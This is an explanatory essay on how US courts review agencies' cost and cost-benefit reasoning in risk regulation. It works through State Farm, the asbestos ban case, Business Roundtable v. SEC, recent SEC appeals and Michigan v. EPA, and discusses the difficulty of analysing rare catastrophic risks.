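# Cost and economic-analysis requirements in court review of risk regulation

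## How courts review an agency's reasons for regulating a risk

Federal agencies in the United States write most of the detailed rules that limit risks to health, safety, the environment and the financial system. They issue these rules to carry out statutes passed by Congress, and people whom a rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down. The court may then have to decide whether the agency paid enough attention to what the rule would cost. Agencies often prepare for that question with a cost-benefit analysis, which compares all the costs and benefits they expect from a regulation, in money where possible. Whether the law requires this analysis, and how good it has to be, has been in dispute for decades. The dispute is sharpest over harms that are very large and very unlikely, since most years would pass without the disaster whether or not the rule existed. A rule against catastrophic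 harm from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would raise this problem acutely.

### One rule, from Congress to the courthouse

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, is about seatbelts. Justice Byron White's opinion (1983) recounts the history of the rule in dispute. In 1966 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to issue vehicle safety standards that "shall be practicable" and "shall meet the need for motor vehicle safety". The following year the Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in every car. Too few people wore them, so in 1969 the department proposed to require "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. These were either airbags or belts that fasten automatically when the door shuts.

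A proposal of this kind begins notice and comment, the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for most federal rules. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send in evidence or objections, and the agency answers the significant ones when it publishes the final rule and its reasons. The studies, comments and answers make up the record, and a court later judges the rule on that record alone. The agency also learns from comments what its rule will cost the people who must obey it. Three departments skipped this step for a 2021 rule on surprise medical bills and later complained in court that they lacked information from doctors. The Fifth Circuit replied in *Texas Medical Association v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the departments could have asked for that information.

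Standard 208 went through about sixty published notices. One Secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976, and his successor reinstated it in 1977, requiring large cars to comply from model year 1982 and all cars by 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. In February 1981, after another change of government, a new Secretary reopened the matter because the car industry was in difficulty, and in April NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement.

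By then rules also had to pass through the White House. An executive order that President Reagan signed that February required agencies to write an economic analysis of each major rule and submit it for review. The current system rests on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. An agency sends a significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), normally once before proposing it and again before making it final. OIRA reads the analysis, collects the views of other departments and can send the rule back. An "economically significant" rule requires the fullest analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines such a rule chiefly as one with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year. Guidance called Circular A-4 explains how to do the analysis. Cordes (2026), who reviewed a later draft of the circular, describes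 the 2003 version as a durable framework. Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were long exempt from OIRA's review, until a presidential order of February 2025 made them subject to it. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* that the Court struck down most of the legal limits protecting these agencies' independence in June 2026.

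After taking comments and holding hearings, NHTSA issued its final rule in October 1981, cancelling the requirement because the manufacturers' plans had changed. In 1977 it had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of those belts could easily be detached and left that way. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on the requirement to protect people better, and that about $1 billion was too much to spend on a doubtful gain.

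The insurer State Farm and an association of insurers sued, even though Standard 208 did not regulate insurers. The law lets anyone concretely injured by a final agency action sue, including people harmed when an agency regulates too little and firms that must pay when it regulates more. States sue often. In *State of California v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr*, 21 states challenged a health-insurance rule in July 2025, one month after the government issued it. Judge Gorton (2026) ruled on the merits thirteen months later.

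### The State Farm test

Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act instructs a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The statute gives little detail about what an agency must do. Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) supplied the working test, under which the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to pass as expert judgement. The court may not replace the agency's choice with one it thinks better, or uphold a rule for reasons the agency never gave.

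The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against NHTSA on airbags. If the problem was that people could detach the seat belts, the obvious remedy was to require airbags, but the agency's statement did not discuss that option. Its lawyers offered reasons in court, citing small cars and public hostility, but the Court would not consider them because the agency had not given them when it made its decision.

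The Court split five to four on the automatic belts, and this half of the case matters more for rules made under uncertainty. Surveys of drivers had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted them because the cars had a device that stopped the engine from starting with the belt undone, and because their buyers were not typical. White accepted that as the sort of judgement an expert agency makes. But he did not accept NHTSA's conclusion that there would be no gain worth having just because the surveys did not prove one. NHTSA had not dealt with the fact that a detached automatic belt works by itself again once somebody reattaches it, or that between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time. White wrote that it was not enough to "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'".

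He also made clear that an agency may act on uncertain evidence. Data often fail to settle a question, and the agency must then use judgement to get from facts and probabilities to a policy, and explain how it did so. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. The agency had said that it expected a small increase in belt use and did not think it worth the money. The nine justices disagreed while applying the same test to the same record, so the test evidently leaves a good deal to the judge. It applies in the same way whether an agency adds a rule or removes one.

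### What a court can order

The Supreme Court sent the question back to the agency (a remand), which changed the outcome. The Justice Department told the Court in a later case that the Secretary had adopted a new Standard 208 requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in from September 1986.

The more drastic order is vacatur, which cancels the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, explains the traditional view that a vacated rule has no legal force against anybody, including people who never sued. To get a rule vacated, a plaintiff only has to show that it is unlawful. A plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction, which commands the parties to do something or to stop, must also prove a harm that no other remedy would cure and show that the order would serve the public interest. A judge may also stay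 a rule, which suspends it while the case is pending. In July 2026 a federal judge stayed parts of a rule on health-insurance marketplaces, as Parduhn (2026) reports in *Judge stays Trump administration policies set to shrink ACA marketplaces*.

Courts sometimes remand a rule but leave it in force while the agency repairs its reasoning. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this practice. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, weighs the seriousness of the error against the disruption that vacating the rule would cause. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gives less weight to disruption. In August 2026 its full court called vacatur the default and wrote that the Act does not "embrace a too-big-to-vacate principle". The D.C. Circuit might therefore leave a safety rule with a bad cost analysis in force while the agency fixes the analysis, while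 the Fifth Circuit might vacate the same rule immediately.

Courts may lose the power to vacate an unlawful rule for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit but expressly left vacatur undecided. The government has since asked it to decide whether courts may order "universal vacatur of agency rules" at all, in a petition filed on 14 October and listed in Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). If the government wins, an unlawful rule could stay in force against everyone except the plaintiffs. Ronald Levin, a law professor, expects that challengers would then need longer to get such rules off the books, according to De La Garza's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026).

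The change would matter much less for a designation, an agency decision to put one named firm or product under stricter rules because of the harm it could cause. The firm that sues over a designation is the one it binds. Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, who doubts that courts may vacate rules for everyone, called vacating an order against a particular party "uncontroversial".

### How cost gets in front of a judge

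Congress can specify in a statute how an agency should treat cost, and a court reviewing the agency's rule then interprets that instruction. Some statutes are explicit. The Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, allows certain safety rules only if their benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to their costs. Others use a less specific term, such as "practicable" in the 1966 vehicle law, and leave the court to decide what it covers. The congressional committees responsible for that law had written that the Secretary would consider "reasonableness of cost" but that safety was to be the overriding concern. A few statutes prohibit agencies from considering cost.

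Challengers can also raise cost under the general duty to be reasonable. Because an agency may not ignore "an important aspect of the problem", a challenger can argue that a rule's cost is such an aspect even where the statute doesn't mention it. *State Farm* gives this argument limited support. White wrote that NHTSA was "correct to look at the costs as well as the benefits" and that it would have to reconsider the costs once it had a better estimate of belt use. But NHTSA had itself given cost as a reason, under a statute whose wording gave it grounds to do so. The opinion does not address an agency that never raises cost under a statute that is silent on it.

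Executive Order 12866 does not give parties a third way to challenge an agency's cost analysis in court. The order tells agencies to regulate only where they have reasonably determined that the benefits justify the costs, so far as the statute allows. Its current text, *Executive Order 12866* (2025), opens with a call for regulation without "unacceptable or unreasonable costs on society". But the order is a president's instruction to his own subordinates. Section 10, on judicial review, describes the order's purpose as improving the "internal management of the Federal Government" and denies that the order creates any right a party could enforce in court. A company therefore cannot win a suit by proving that an agency broke the order, even if OIRA let a poor analysis through.

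The analysis itself, however, goes into the record that a judge reads. In 1983, Justice White quoted NHTSA's own regulatory impact analysis against it. The agency had written in that analysis, dated October 1981, that it had no basis for changing its earlier finding that airbags were sound and effective. The order therefore has a considerable indirect effect in court, because it makes agencies produce a document full of estimates, which their opponents then search for mistakes.

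### Numbers, money and the disaster that has not happened

An agency can consider a cost without quantifying it, and can quantify a benefit without monetising it. NHTSA considered cost when it judged the expense of the belts unreasonable. Quantifying means expressing something as a number, as NHTSA did in 1980 when it estimated that automatic protection in every car would save 9,000 more lives a year. Monetising means converting that number into money. For deaths, agencies now use the value of a statistical life, a sum for one death avoided that economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. Much of the case law concerns how far a court can make an unwilling agency quantify or monetise costs and benefits.

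When a harm is uncertain, analysts work with its expected value: the size of the harm multiplied by the probability that it happens. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and would rule out an industrial accident that does $100 billion of damage. If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $100 billion × 0.001, or $100 million a year, and the rule is worth twice what it costs. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the rule costs five times what it saves. (A break-even analysis would report the probability at which the two sides are equal, here 1 in 2,000.)

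An agency can estimate the probability of a fatal car crash from past counts. Crashes killed 46,300 Americans in 1982, and the next year's number was unlikely to be wildly different. There is no such count for an accident that has never happened, and even a long period without one reveals little about its probability. Fifty years without the accident would have about a 95% chance of occurring if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, and a 99.5% chance if it were 1 in 10,000. Those years barely help to tell the two risks apart, even though a rule may be justified at the higher risk and not at the lower. The agency has to estimate the probability from models, near misses or expert opinion, and it usually has to estimate how much of the risk its rule would remove in the same way. Under *State Farm*, the agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made, which is difficult when nobody has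 observed the most important fact, the accident's probability.

Judges and scholars disagree about when and how the law requires an agency to consider costs. Some hold that an agency must measure costs and benefits, in money where it can, and that a court should strike down a rule if the figures are missing or unsound. Others hold that an agency must weigh costs against benefits before it regulates but may do so in words where figures would be guesswork. Still others hold that a court should review an agency's treatment of cost only where Congress, in the statute at hand, told the agency to consider it.

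## The view that an agency must measure costs and benefits

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, Masur and Posner (2017) argue that courts should insist on numbers. They give the example of an agency that limits a pollutant and explains that pollution causes harm and less harm is better. That explanation is true, but it would support any limit, so it doesn't show a judge why the agency chose this one. If courts accept such reasons, Masur and Posner write, an agency can do what it likes as long as it follows the right procedure and avoids provably false statements.

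Masur and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, weigh agencies' expertise against their biases. Agency staff know more about their subject than judges do, which is a reason for judges to defer to them. But officials may favour a rule because of their ideology, because the public wants action, or because the president favours it. Judges have biases too, and Masur and Posner admit that which group is more biased is an empirical question. They expect judges to be less biased, since the federal courts include appointees of both parties and a president cannot fire a judge.

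Numbers ease the trade-off because a non-expert can use them to check an expert's judgment. The head of a drug company may know little chemistry, but before she approves a new drug, she can ask the division proposing it for a net present value, an estimate in today's money of what the drug will earn minus what it will cost. If side effects could lead to lawsuits, the division must also put a figure on that risk. The figure may be little better than a guess, but she can see how much the case for the drug depends on it and check later how accurate it was.

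Judges can check much of a cost-benefit analysis without training in economics. They can see whether the agency put a figure on each cost and benefit, converted the figures into dollars and found that the benefits were larger. Masur and Posner think this is no harder than checking that an agency met its deadlines for public comment. Many deeper mistakes are also easy to spot. An agency may use two different numbers for the same cost, or ignore the dangers of what people will use instead of a banned product. It may discount costs (give less weight to those further in the future) without discounting benefits. Conflicting studies are harder to assess, but judges already have to decide between rival experts in private lawsuits.

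The requirement to measure costs and benefits applies to deregulation too. Masur and Posner, writing in February 2017 just after a change of president, open with the example of the repeal of a rule on greenhouse gases. An agency has to issue a new rule to cancel an old one. They argue that a court should strike down the repeal if the old rule did more good than harm by the agency's own figures. They reject the complaint that cost-benefit analysis always favours business, and point to the rules that limit how much banks can rely on borrowed money. An analysis would have supported tightening those rules when they were lax, but might support loosening them now that they are much stricter.

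Masur and Posner defend two court decisions that they describe as the most vilified in administrative law. One is about asbestos and the other about elections to company boards.

### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued and won in the Fifth Circuit (*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991).

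The Act required the EPA to consider economic effects. It also required "substantial evidence" to support a rule, which the court treated as a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review. Even so, Judge Jerry Smith wrote that Congress had not demanded "an exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis".

He objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. It had looked at five versions of the ban, but these differed only in their dates. It had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost, so it could not show that a ban was the least burdensome adequate option. The comparison also made the ban look better than it was, because the EPA assumed that without a ban, employers would not use the protective technology already available.

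Smith then went through the EPA's own figures for particular products.

| Product banned | Lives saved over thirteen years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | about 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

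Masur and Posner report that the EPA valued a statistical life at $4.5 million in 1984 and $5.75 million in 1997. They calculate that the whole asbestos ban cost about $2.3 million per life saved, and the ban on asbestos brakes for new cars only about $660,000. The ban as a whole therefore cost less per life saved than the EPA's value of a life. A judge who saw only the total would not have known that several parts of the ban, including the one on shingles, cost far more than that value.

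The EPA defended the expensive parts of the ban by pointing to lives it would save after 2000, which the agency had left out of its calculations and listed as "unquantified benefits". The Fifth Circuit replied that such benefits "never were intended as a trump card", though they could tip the balance in a close case. The court accepted that an agency might be unable to quantify some benefits even after its best attempt. But most of these benefits were unquantified because the EPA had stopped its count after thirteen years. A worker aged twenty would still have been at risk more than thirty years after the count ended.

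The EPA could have offered a rough calculation like this one instead. At $5.75 million a life, the pipe ban would have needed to save about 22 lives to justify even the lowest estimate of its cost, $128 million. The EPA's highest estimate of lives saved, without discounting, was about four. The ban was therefore worth its cost only if it saved about 18 more people after 2000, and a court could have compared that number with the evidence on exposure.

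The court also faulted the EPA for refusing to assess the substitutes for asbestos. Smith reasoned that a death counts the same whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. The agency conceded that making PVC pipe might carry a cancer risk similar to making asbestos pipe. For brakes, which accounted for most of the lives saved, the court found the evidence impressive and the cost per life low. But a study the EPA had commissioned raised doubts about the safety of asbestos-free replacement brakes, and the agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result.

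The court sent the rule back, but the EPA did not issue a corrected version. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, only the 1989 rule's ban on new uses survived. The EPA stopped using the Act to ban chemicals, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act "a dead letter". Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

Nakayama (1992) praised the decision as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation. The ban on asbestos shingles supports that view. But the court also struck down the ban on asbestos brakes for new cars, which it thought reasonable except that the EPA had not studied the alternatives. Masur and Posner concede that the judges might have done better to leave the rule in force while the EPA improved its analysis, and that the law of the time did not clearly require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

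### Business Roundtable v. SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, assessed the costs and benefits of its rules voluntarily for decades. Since 1996, a statute has also required it to consider, in addition to investor protection, whether a rule "will promote efficiency, competition, and capital formation". *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* dates the courts' demand for economic findings to before that law.

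The D.C. Circuit began to enforce the duty strictly in 2005. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, it sent back a rule on mutual fund boards and held that the SEC must "determine as best it can the economic implications of the rule". In *American Equity v. SEC* (2010), it vacated a rule on annuities because the SEC had not established how well existing law protected buyers.

The next rule to fail governed how shareholders choose a company's directors. Most shareholders vote by returning a ballot that the company sends before its annual meeting, and this ballot normally lists only the board's candidates. A shareholder who wants someone else has to send separate materials and campaign for votes, which is called a proxy contest. In August 2010 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a cheaper alternative, Rule 14a-11. It let shareholders who had held at least 3% of the voting power for three years put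 candidates on the company's ballot, with up to 500 words in support of each. A company had to accept one such candidate or enough to fill a quarter of the board, whichever was more. Shareholders who wanted to take control of the company could not use the rule.

Two business associations challenged an SEC rule in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit went through the agency's economic reasoning and found fault with nearly all of it.

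The SEC's clearest omission was the cost to companies of opposing candidates they did not want. The Chamber of Commerce had told the SEC that recent proxy contests cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. The SEC answered that the cost might be lower, partly because directors' legal duties might stop them from spending company money on a contest. Ginsburg dismissed this as "mere speculation". The SEC had no example of a board holding back, and the American Bar Association had advised that directors would have a duty to oppose a candidate they thought inferior. The SEC also argued that the 3% threshold would limit the number of candidates, but this would not affect the cost of each contest. The SEC gave no estimate and did not claim that one was impossible.

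The SEC also left out the costs of distracting managers and taking up directors' time in contested elections, reasoning that these came from shareholders' existing right under state law to elect directors. Ginsburg objected that an economic analysis has to count the costs that the rule adds. If a rule leads to ten more contests, the distraction they cause is a cost of the rule, even though state law gave shareholders the vote. The SEC had not applied its state-law reasoning to the benefits, which it credited to the rule in full.

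The SEC also counted the contests inconsistently. It first predicted that 269 companies a year would receive nominations, then cut this to 51, mainly because it had tightened the conditions for using the rule. The court accepted the lower figure as reasonable. But when the SEC described how much shareholders would save on printing and postage, it cited letters with predictions of heavy use, including one of nominations at hundreds of companies. When it described the costs of campaigning, it assumed that contests would be rare. It never estimated how many of the new contests would simply replace traditional ones, so it could not tell how many extra contests the rule would produce.

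Several commenters worried that pension funds run by unions and state governments might use the threat of nominating a director to win something for their members, such as better benefits for unionised staff. The company would bear a cost even if the candidate lost or never stood. The SEC thought that investors who had held 3% for three years were unlikely to damage the company, and that its disclosure requirements would alert other shareholders to a nominator's narrow interests. The court held that this did not answer the commenters' argument that such funds might care more about jobs than about the share price.

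The SEC expected the rule's benefits to include better company performance under directors elected against the board's wishes. But one study in the record found that companies where such directors won seats did 19% to 40% worse than similar companies over the next two years. The SEC set aside this study and others like it because it doubted their methods. It relied instead on two more favourable studies, although it admitted that the long-term findings of one were "difficult to interpret". Ginsburg found those two studies "relatively unpersuasive" and the evidence as a whole too mixed to support the SEC's conclusion.

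Finally, the SEC had applied the rule to investment companies such as mutual funds. Federal law already gives their shareholders extra protection, including a vote on the contract with the fund's manager, and the SEC barely explained what the rule would add. The same directors often sit on the board of every fund that one firm manages, so an outsider elected to a single board would force the funds to hold separate meetings. The SEC suggested confidentiality agreements as a partial remedy, without evidence that they would work. It also said that the cost would arise only if shareholders elected the outsider, which Ginsburg called "an unutterably mindless reason".

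The court vacated the rule, which had never taken effect because the SEC had suspended it when the associations sued. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*, the SEC announced in September 2011 that it would not seek further review.

### Cases since 2023

Other appeals courts have since applied similar reasoning to the SEC. *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a Fifth Circuit case, concerned a rule requiring companies to disclose more about purchases of their own shares, including the reasons for them. The SEC said it could not quantify most of the rule's economic effects, but the court found that it had not responded adequately to the challengers, who had suggested ways to do so during the comment period. An agency that says it cannot quantify a rule's effects must therefore respond to commenters who propose methods. The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct the defects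 and vacated the rule in December 2023 after the SEC failed to do so.

In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the Fifth Circuit faulted the SEC for not analyzing the combined effect of two rules. One required investors to report loans of securities, and the other covered short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. People borrow shares mostly to sell them short, so the two rules overlapped. The SEC adopted both at one meeting in October 2023, little more than an hour apart. It said it had left the short-sale rule out of its analysis of the lending rule because the former was still only a proposal, a justification Judge Cory Wilson called a "short-cutting fiction".

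The challengers lost on every other point, and Wilson stressed that he was not setting a general rule about cumulative costs. The court told the SEC to "consider and quantify" the combined impact. It left both rules in force while the SEC did so, because it thought the SEC could probably justify them. Miller's *SEC Eyes Changes to Short Sale Rule After Hedge Funds' Court Win* reports that the SEC's chairman then said the agency would evaluate the rules in light of the decision. Congress had ordered the SEC to require reporting of short sales, so the agency could not simply drop the requirement.

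A month earlier, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had ruled on an outdated analysis in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). The case concerned the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock trades that regulators use to investigate crashes and misconduct. In 2016 the SEC had estimated that the system would cost at most $65 million to build and $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022 the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body had spent $518 million on it, and running costs were approaching $200 million a year. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan for dividing the costs that let the exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. It declined to redo the 2016 analysis because that analysis had used the best information available at the time.

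The court held that the SEC had to consider the new costs. The SEC had also failed to consider what would happen if the exchanges set the budget and the brokers paid for everything. Judge Andrew Brasher vacated the funding order but delayed the vacatur for 60 days so that the SEC could do the missing work. He called the choice of remedy close. The unexplained shift of all the costs to brokers justified vacatur, though the outdated analysis alone might not have.

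Brasher based this ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act and did not decide whether the SEC had broken its own statute. His reasoning could therefore apply to agencies without a similar statute, at least when they rely on an old analysis that has turned out to be badly wrong.

After the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) put the system's annual cost at $250 million and reported that the SEC might scrap it. In 2026 the same challengers returned to the Eleventh Circuit to contest another SEC order. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), as did twelve members of Congress in the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026). The case was pending in May.

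### Whose judgment counts

Nearly all the scholars who have written about the asbestos and board-election cases think the judges overstepped. Cox and Baucom (2012) describe *Business Roundtable* as a "usurpation" of the SEC's authority to make rules. The 1996 statute told the SEC to "consider" efficiency, competition and capital formation, but did not mention quantifying anything. Ahdieh, in *Re-Analyzing Cost-Benefit Analysis*, points out that courts had shown little interest in second-guessing the SEC's assessments until the D.C. Circuit had a "dramatic change of heart". Congress had not changed the statute's wording in the meantime. Mongone argues that how strictly a court should review the SEC's conclusions depends on how much analysis Congress intended, which the statute leaves unclear.

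The critics find their best evidence in how the court treated the studies. In *State Farm*, Justice White let the highway safety agency discount surveys of drivers because weighing such evidence was the agency's job. Ginsburg weighed the studies himself and disagreed with the SEC. Even Masur and Posner accept that a court should sometimes defer to an agency on the quality of academic research.

They have a better reply on the other faults. A judge needs no training in economics to see that an agency contradicts itself if it expects many contests when adding up the benefits and few when adding up the costs. But a court could have struck down the rule for that contradiction under *State Farm*, even if the agency had no duty to produce numbers. *Business Roundtable* is therefore weaker support for mandatory measurement than its reputation suggests. The fault that most directly involved a missing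 number was the SEC's failure to estimate the cost of campaigns, for which data were available. Even there, the D.C. Circuit faulted the SEC for failing to quantify costs "or to explain why those costs could not be quantified", so an agency with a good explanation might have won. The same court has also been more lenient in later cases.

*The Long Road Back* (2012) agrees that the rule was "clearly flawed" but doubts that poor cost-benefit analysis was the cause. It points instead to how the SEC makes decisions. On that view, more economic analysis would not have saved the rule.

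Another common objection is that many of the numbers would be guesses. For example, allowing outside candidates might make managers more careful and so lower companies' cost of raising money, or it might change nothing because the outsiders would nearly always lose. Two other law professors, Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, add that officials often rely on experience they cannot document, sometimes have to act fast, and face some risks that nobody can reliably quantify.

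Masur and Posner argue that an agency should usually not issue a rule if it cannot tell whether the rule will do more good than harm, unless it has good reason to hurry. If its staff have good grounds to believe that a benefit exists but lack data, the agency should publish its best estimate and explain why it has no firmer figure. It may then regulate if total benefits, including that estimate, exceed total costs, and it should later check the estimate against what happened.

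Masur and Posner give the example of a pollutant that causes headaches, where the agency knows the effect but not what avoiding a headache is worth. Researchers can find that out later. They cannot check an estimate of a very rare accident's probability in the same way, since even decades without an accident reveal little about how likely one is. An agency may therefore never be able to show that a rule against such an accident does more good than harm, and under Masur and Posner's approach it should usually not regulate. Mistakenly failing to regulate the headache pollutant would do little harm, but a single such mistake about a catastrophe could cause losses greater than the approach had saved by stopping many wasteful rules.

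## The view that costs must be weighed but need not be measured

Some judges and scholars think an agency must weigh cost but need not measure it. They regard ignoring cost as irrational, because money spent on a small danger is not available for a larger one. But they expect that a court that insists on numbers will strike down rules with real benefits.

Mercury from power plants is a good example. It builds up in fish, and the EPA found in the 1990s that some children whose mothers took in high doses during pregnancy were slow to walk and talk. To put a money value on a cut in emissions, the EPA has to know how much less mercury would reach the fish, how much of that fish pregnant women eat, how much harm the smaller dose would spare each child, and what avoiding that harm is worth. If it can't answer any one of these questions, it can't calculate a total. A court that then disregards the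 benefit treats it as zero, which is about the least plausible value given the medical evidence.

Masur and Posner would have the agency use its best estimate when it lacks the data to measure a benefit. Critics reply that such a guess is no more reliable than the reasons behind it, so a judge can review the reasons instead. In their view, an agency should measure what it can. When it can't measure a benefit, it should describe the benefit, explain why it has no figure, and say why it thinks the benefit is worth the cost.

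### Michigan v. EPA

The main authority for this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which concerned a special provision for power plants. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to limit emissions of more than 180 hazardous air pollutants. For most industries, whether the EPA had to regulate a plant depended on how much it emitted. Power plants also had to meet new limits on emissions that cause acid rain, and meeting them might reduce their hazardous emissions too. Congress therefore told the EPA to study the danger that would remain, and to regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary" after considering the study.

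The EPA finished the study in 1998 and made the finding in December 2000. It considered regulation appropriate because the pollution endangered health and plants could reduce it, and necessary because the acid rain limits would not remove the danger. It added that it would examine the cost of controls when it wrote the limits. The EPA reversed the finding in 2005, but the D.C. Circuit threw out the reversal in 2008. In 2012 the agency reaffirmed the finding and issued the limits, known as the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards. By then it had taken a firmer position on cost, writing that "costs should not be considered" in deciding whether to regulate power plants.

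The EPA did estimate the cost, in the regulatory impact analysis that the president's executive order required. The agency expected power plants to pay $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants at $4 million to $6 million a year, so the cost was 1,600 to 2,400 times as large.

The $4 million to $6 million covered only the benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants that the EPA could quantify, chiefly the effect on the intelligence of children whose families ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. The same equipment would also reduce soot and sulphur dioxide, which the hazardous-pollutant program doesn't cover. With these ancillary benefits, which some summaries of the case leave out, the EPA's total came to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, or roughly four to nine times the cost. The EPA expected 4,200 to 11,000 fewer early deaths a year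 from heart and lung disease. The total works out to $8 million to $9 million per death avoided, so the value the EPA put on these lives probably accounts for most of it.

Industry groups and twenty-three states challenged the rule. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2014, with Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissenting on cost. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in June 2015.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally includes every relevant factor, and that in this setting it required "at least some attention to cost". He thought it would be irrational to make an industry spend billions "in return for a few dollars" of benefit to health or the environment. He defined cost broadly, as any disadvantage of regulating. The government had conceded in court that, on its reading, the EPA would still find regulation appropriate even if the control technology harmed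 people's health more than the pollution did. Scalia answered that no regulation is appropriate "if it does significantly more harm than good".

The rest of the provision supported Scalia's reading. It required a separate study of mercury's environmental effects and the cost of controlling it. The EPA had cited that study as evidence that environmental effects mattered to its decision, but had disregarded the mention of cost. Scalia also rejected the argument that the EPA could consider cost later, when it set the limits. He compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because one plans to consider it when choosing the sound system.

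The Court held that the EPA had to consider cost, above all the cost of compliance, before deciding whether to regulate. It expressly did not hold that the law required a "formal cost-benefit analysis" that assigns a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. The EPA could decide how to account for cost, within the limits of reasonable interpretation.

The majority also left open whether ancillary benefits could count. Some of the rule's defenders asked the Court to uphold it because its total benefits clearly exceeded its cost. But the EPA had admitted that the impact analysis "played no role" in its finding, so the Court could not rely on that analysis.

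### What the nine justices agreed on

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by three other justices, dissented but agreed that the rule would have been unreasonable if the EPA had ignored cost. In her view, unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency must take costs into account "in some manner" before it imposes a significant burden. She also agreed that an agency need not conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis each time. All nine justices therefore accepted that the EPA had to consider cost at some point and could do so without expressing every cost and benefit in dollars. Kagan stated the duty more broadly than Scalia, who was interpreting one phrase and acknowledged that it might not include cost in other settings.

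The justices disagreed about when the EPA had to consider cost. Kagan argued that nobody could know the cost in 2000, because it depended on limits that the EPA had not yet written. She also thought cost had shaped those limits at every stage. The EPA sorts plants into categories and requires each plant to match the average emissions of the cleanest 12% in its category. Those cleanest plants are businesses, so they had presumably found that level affordable. The EPA set an easier standard for plants in places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which have less choice of fuel and higher running costs. For nearly all plants, it declined to set limits stricter than the required minimum because they would cost too much. Kagan compared the EPA to a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices, knowing there will be time to shop around.

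Scalia replied that the cleanest plants might be clean because other laws had forced them to be, whatever the expense. Later adjustments might also make a bad rule only slightly cheaper. If a regulation brought $5 million in benefits, he reasoned, cutting its cost from $11 billion to $10 billion would not make it appropriate. But his main answer was that the EPA had never given Kagan's reasons, because it had called cost irrelevant rather than saying it would consider cost later.

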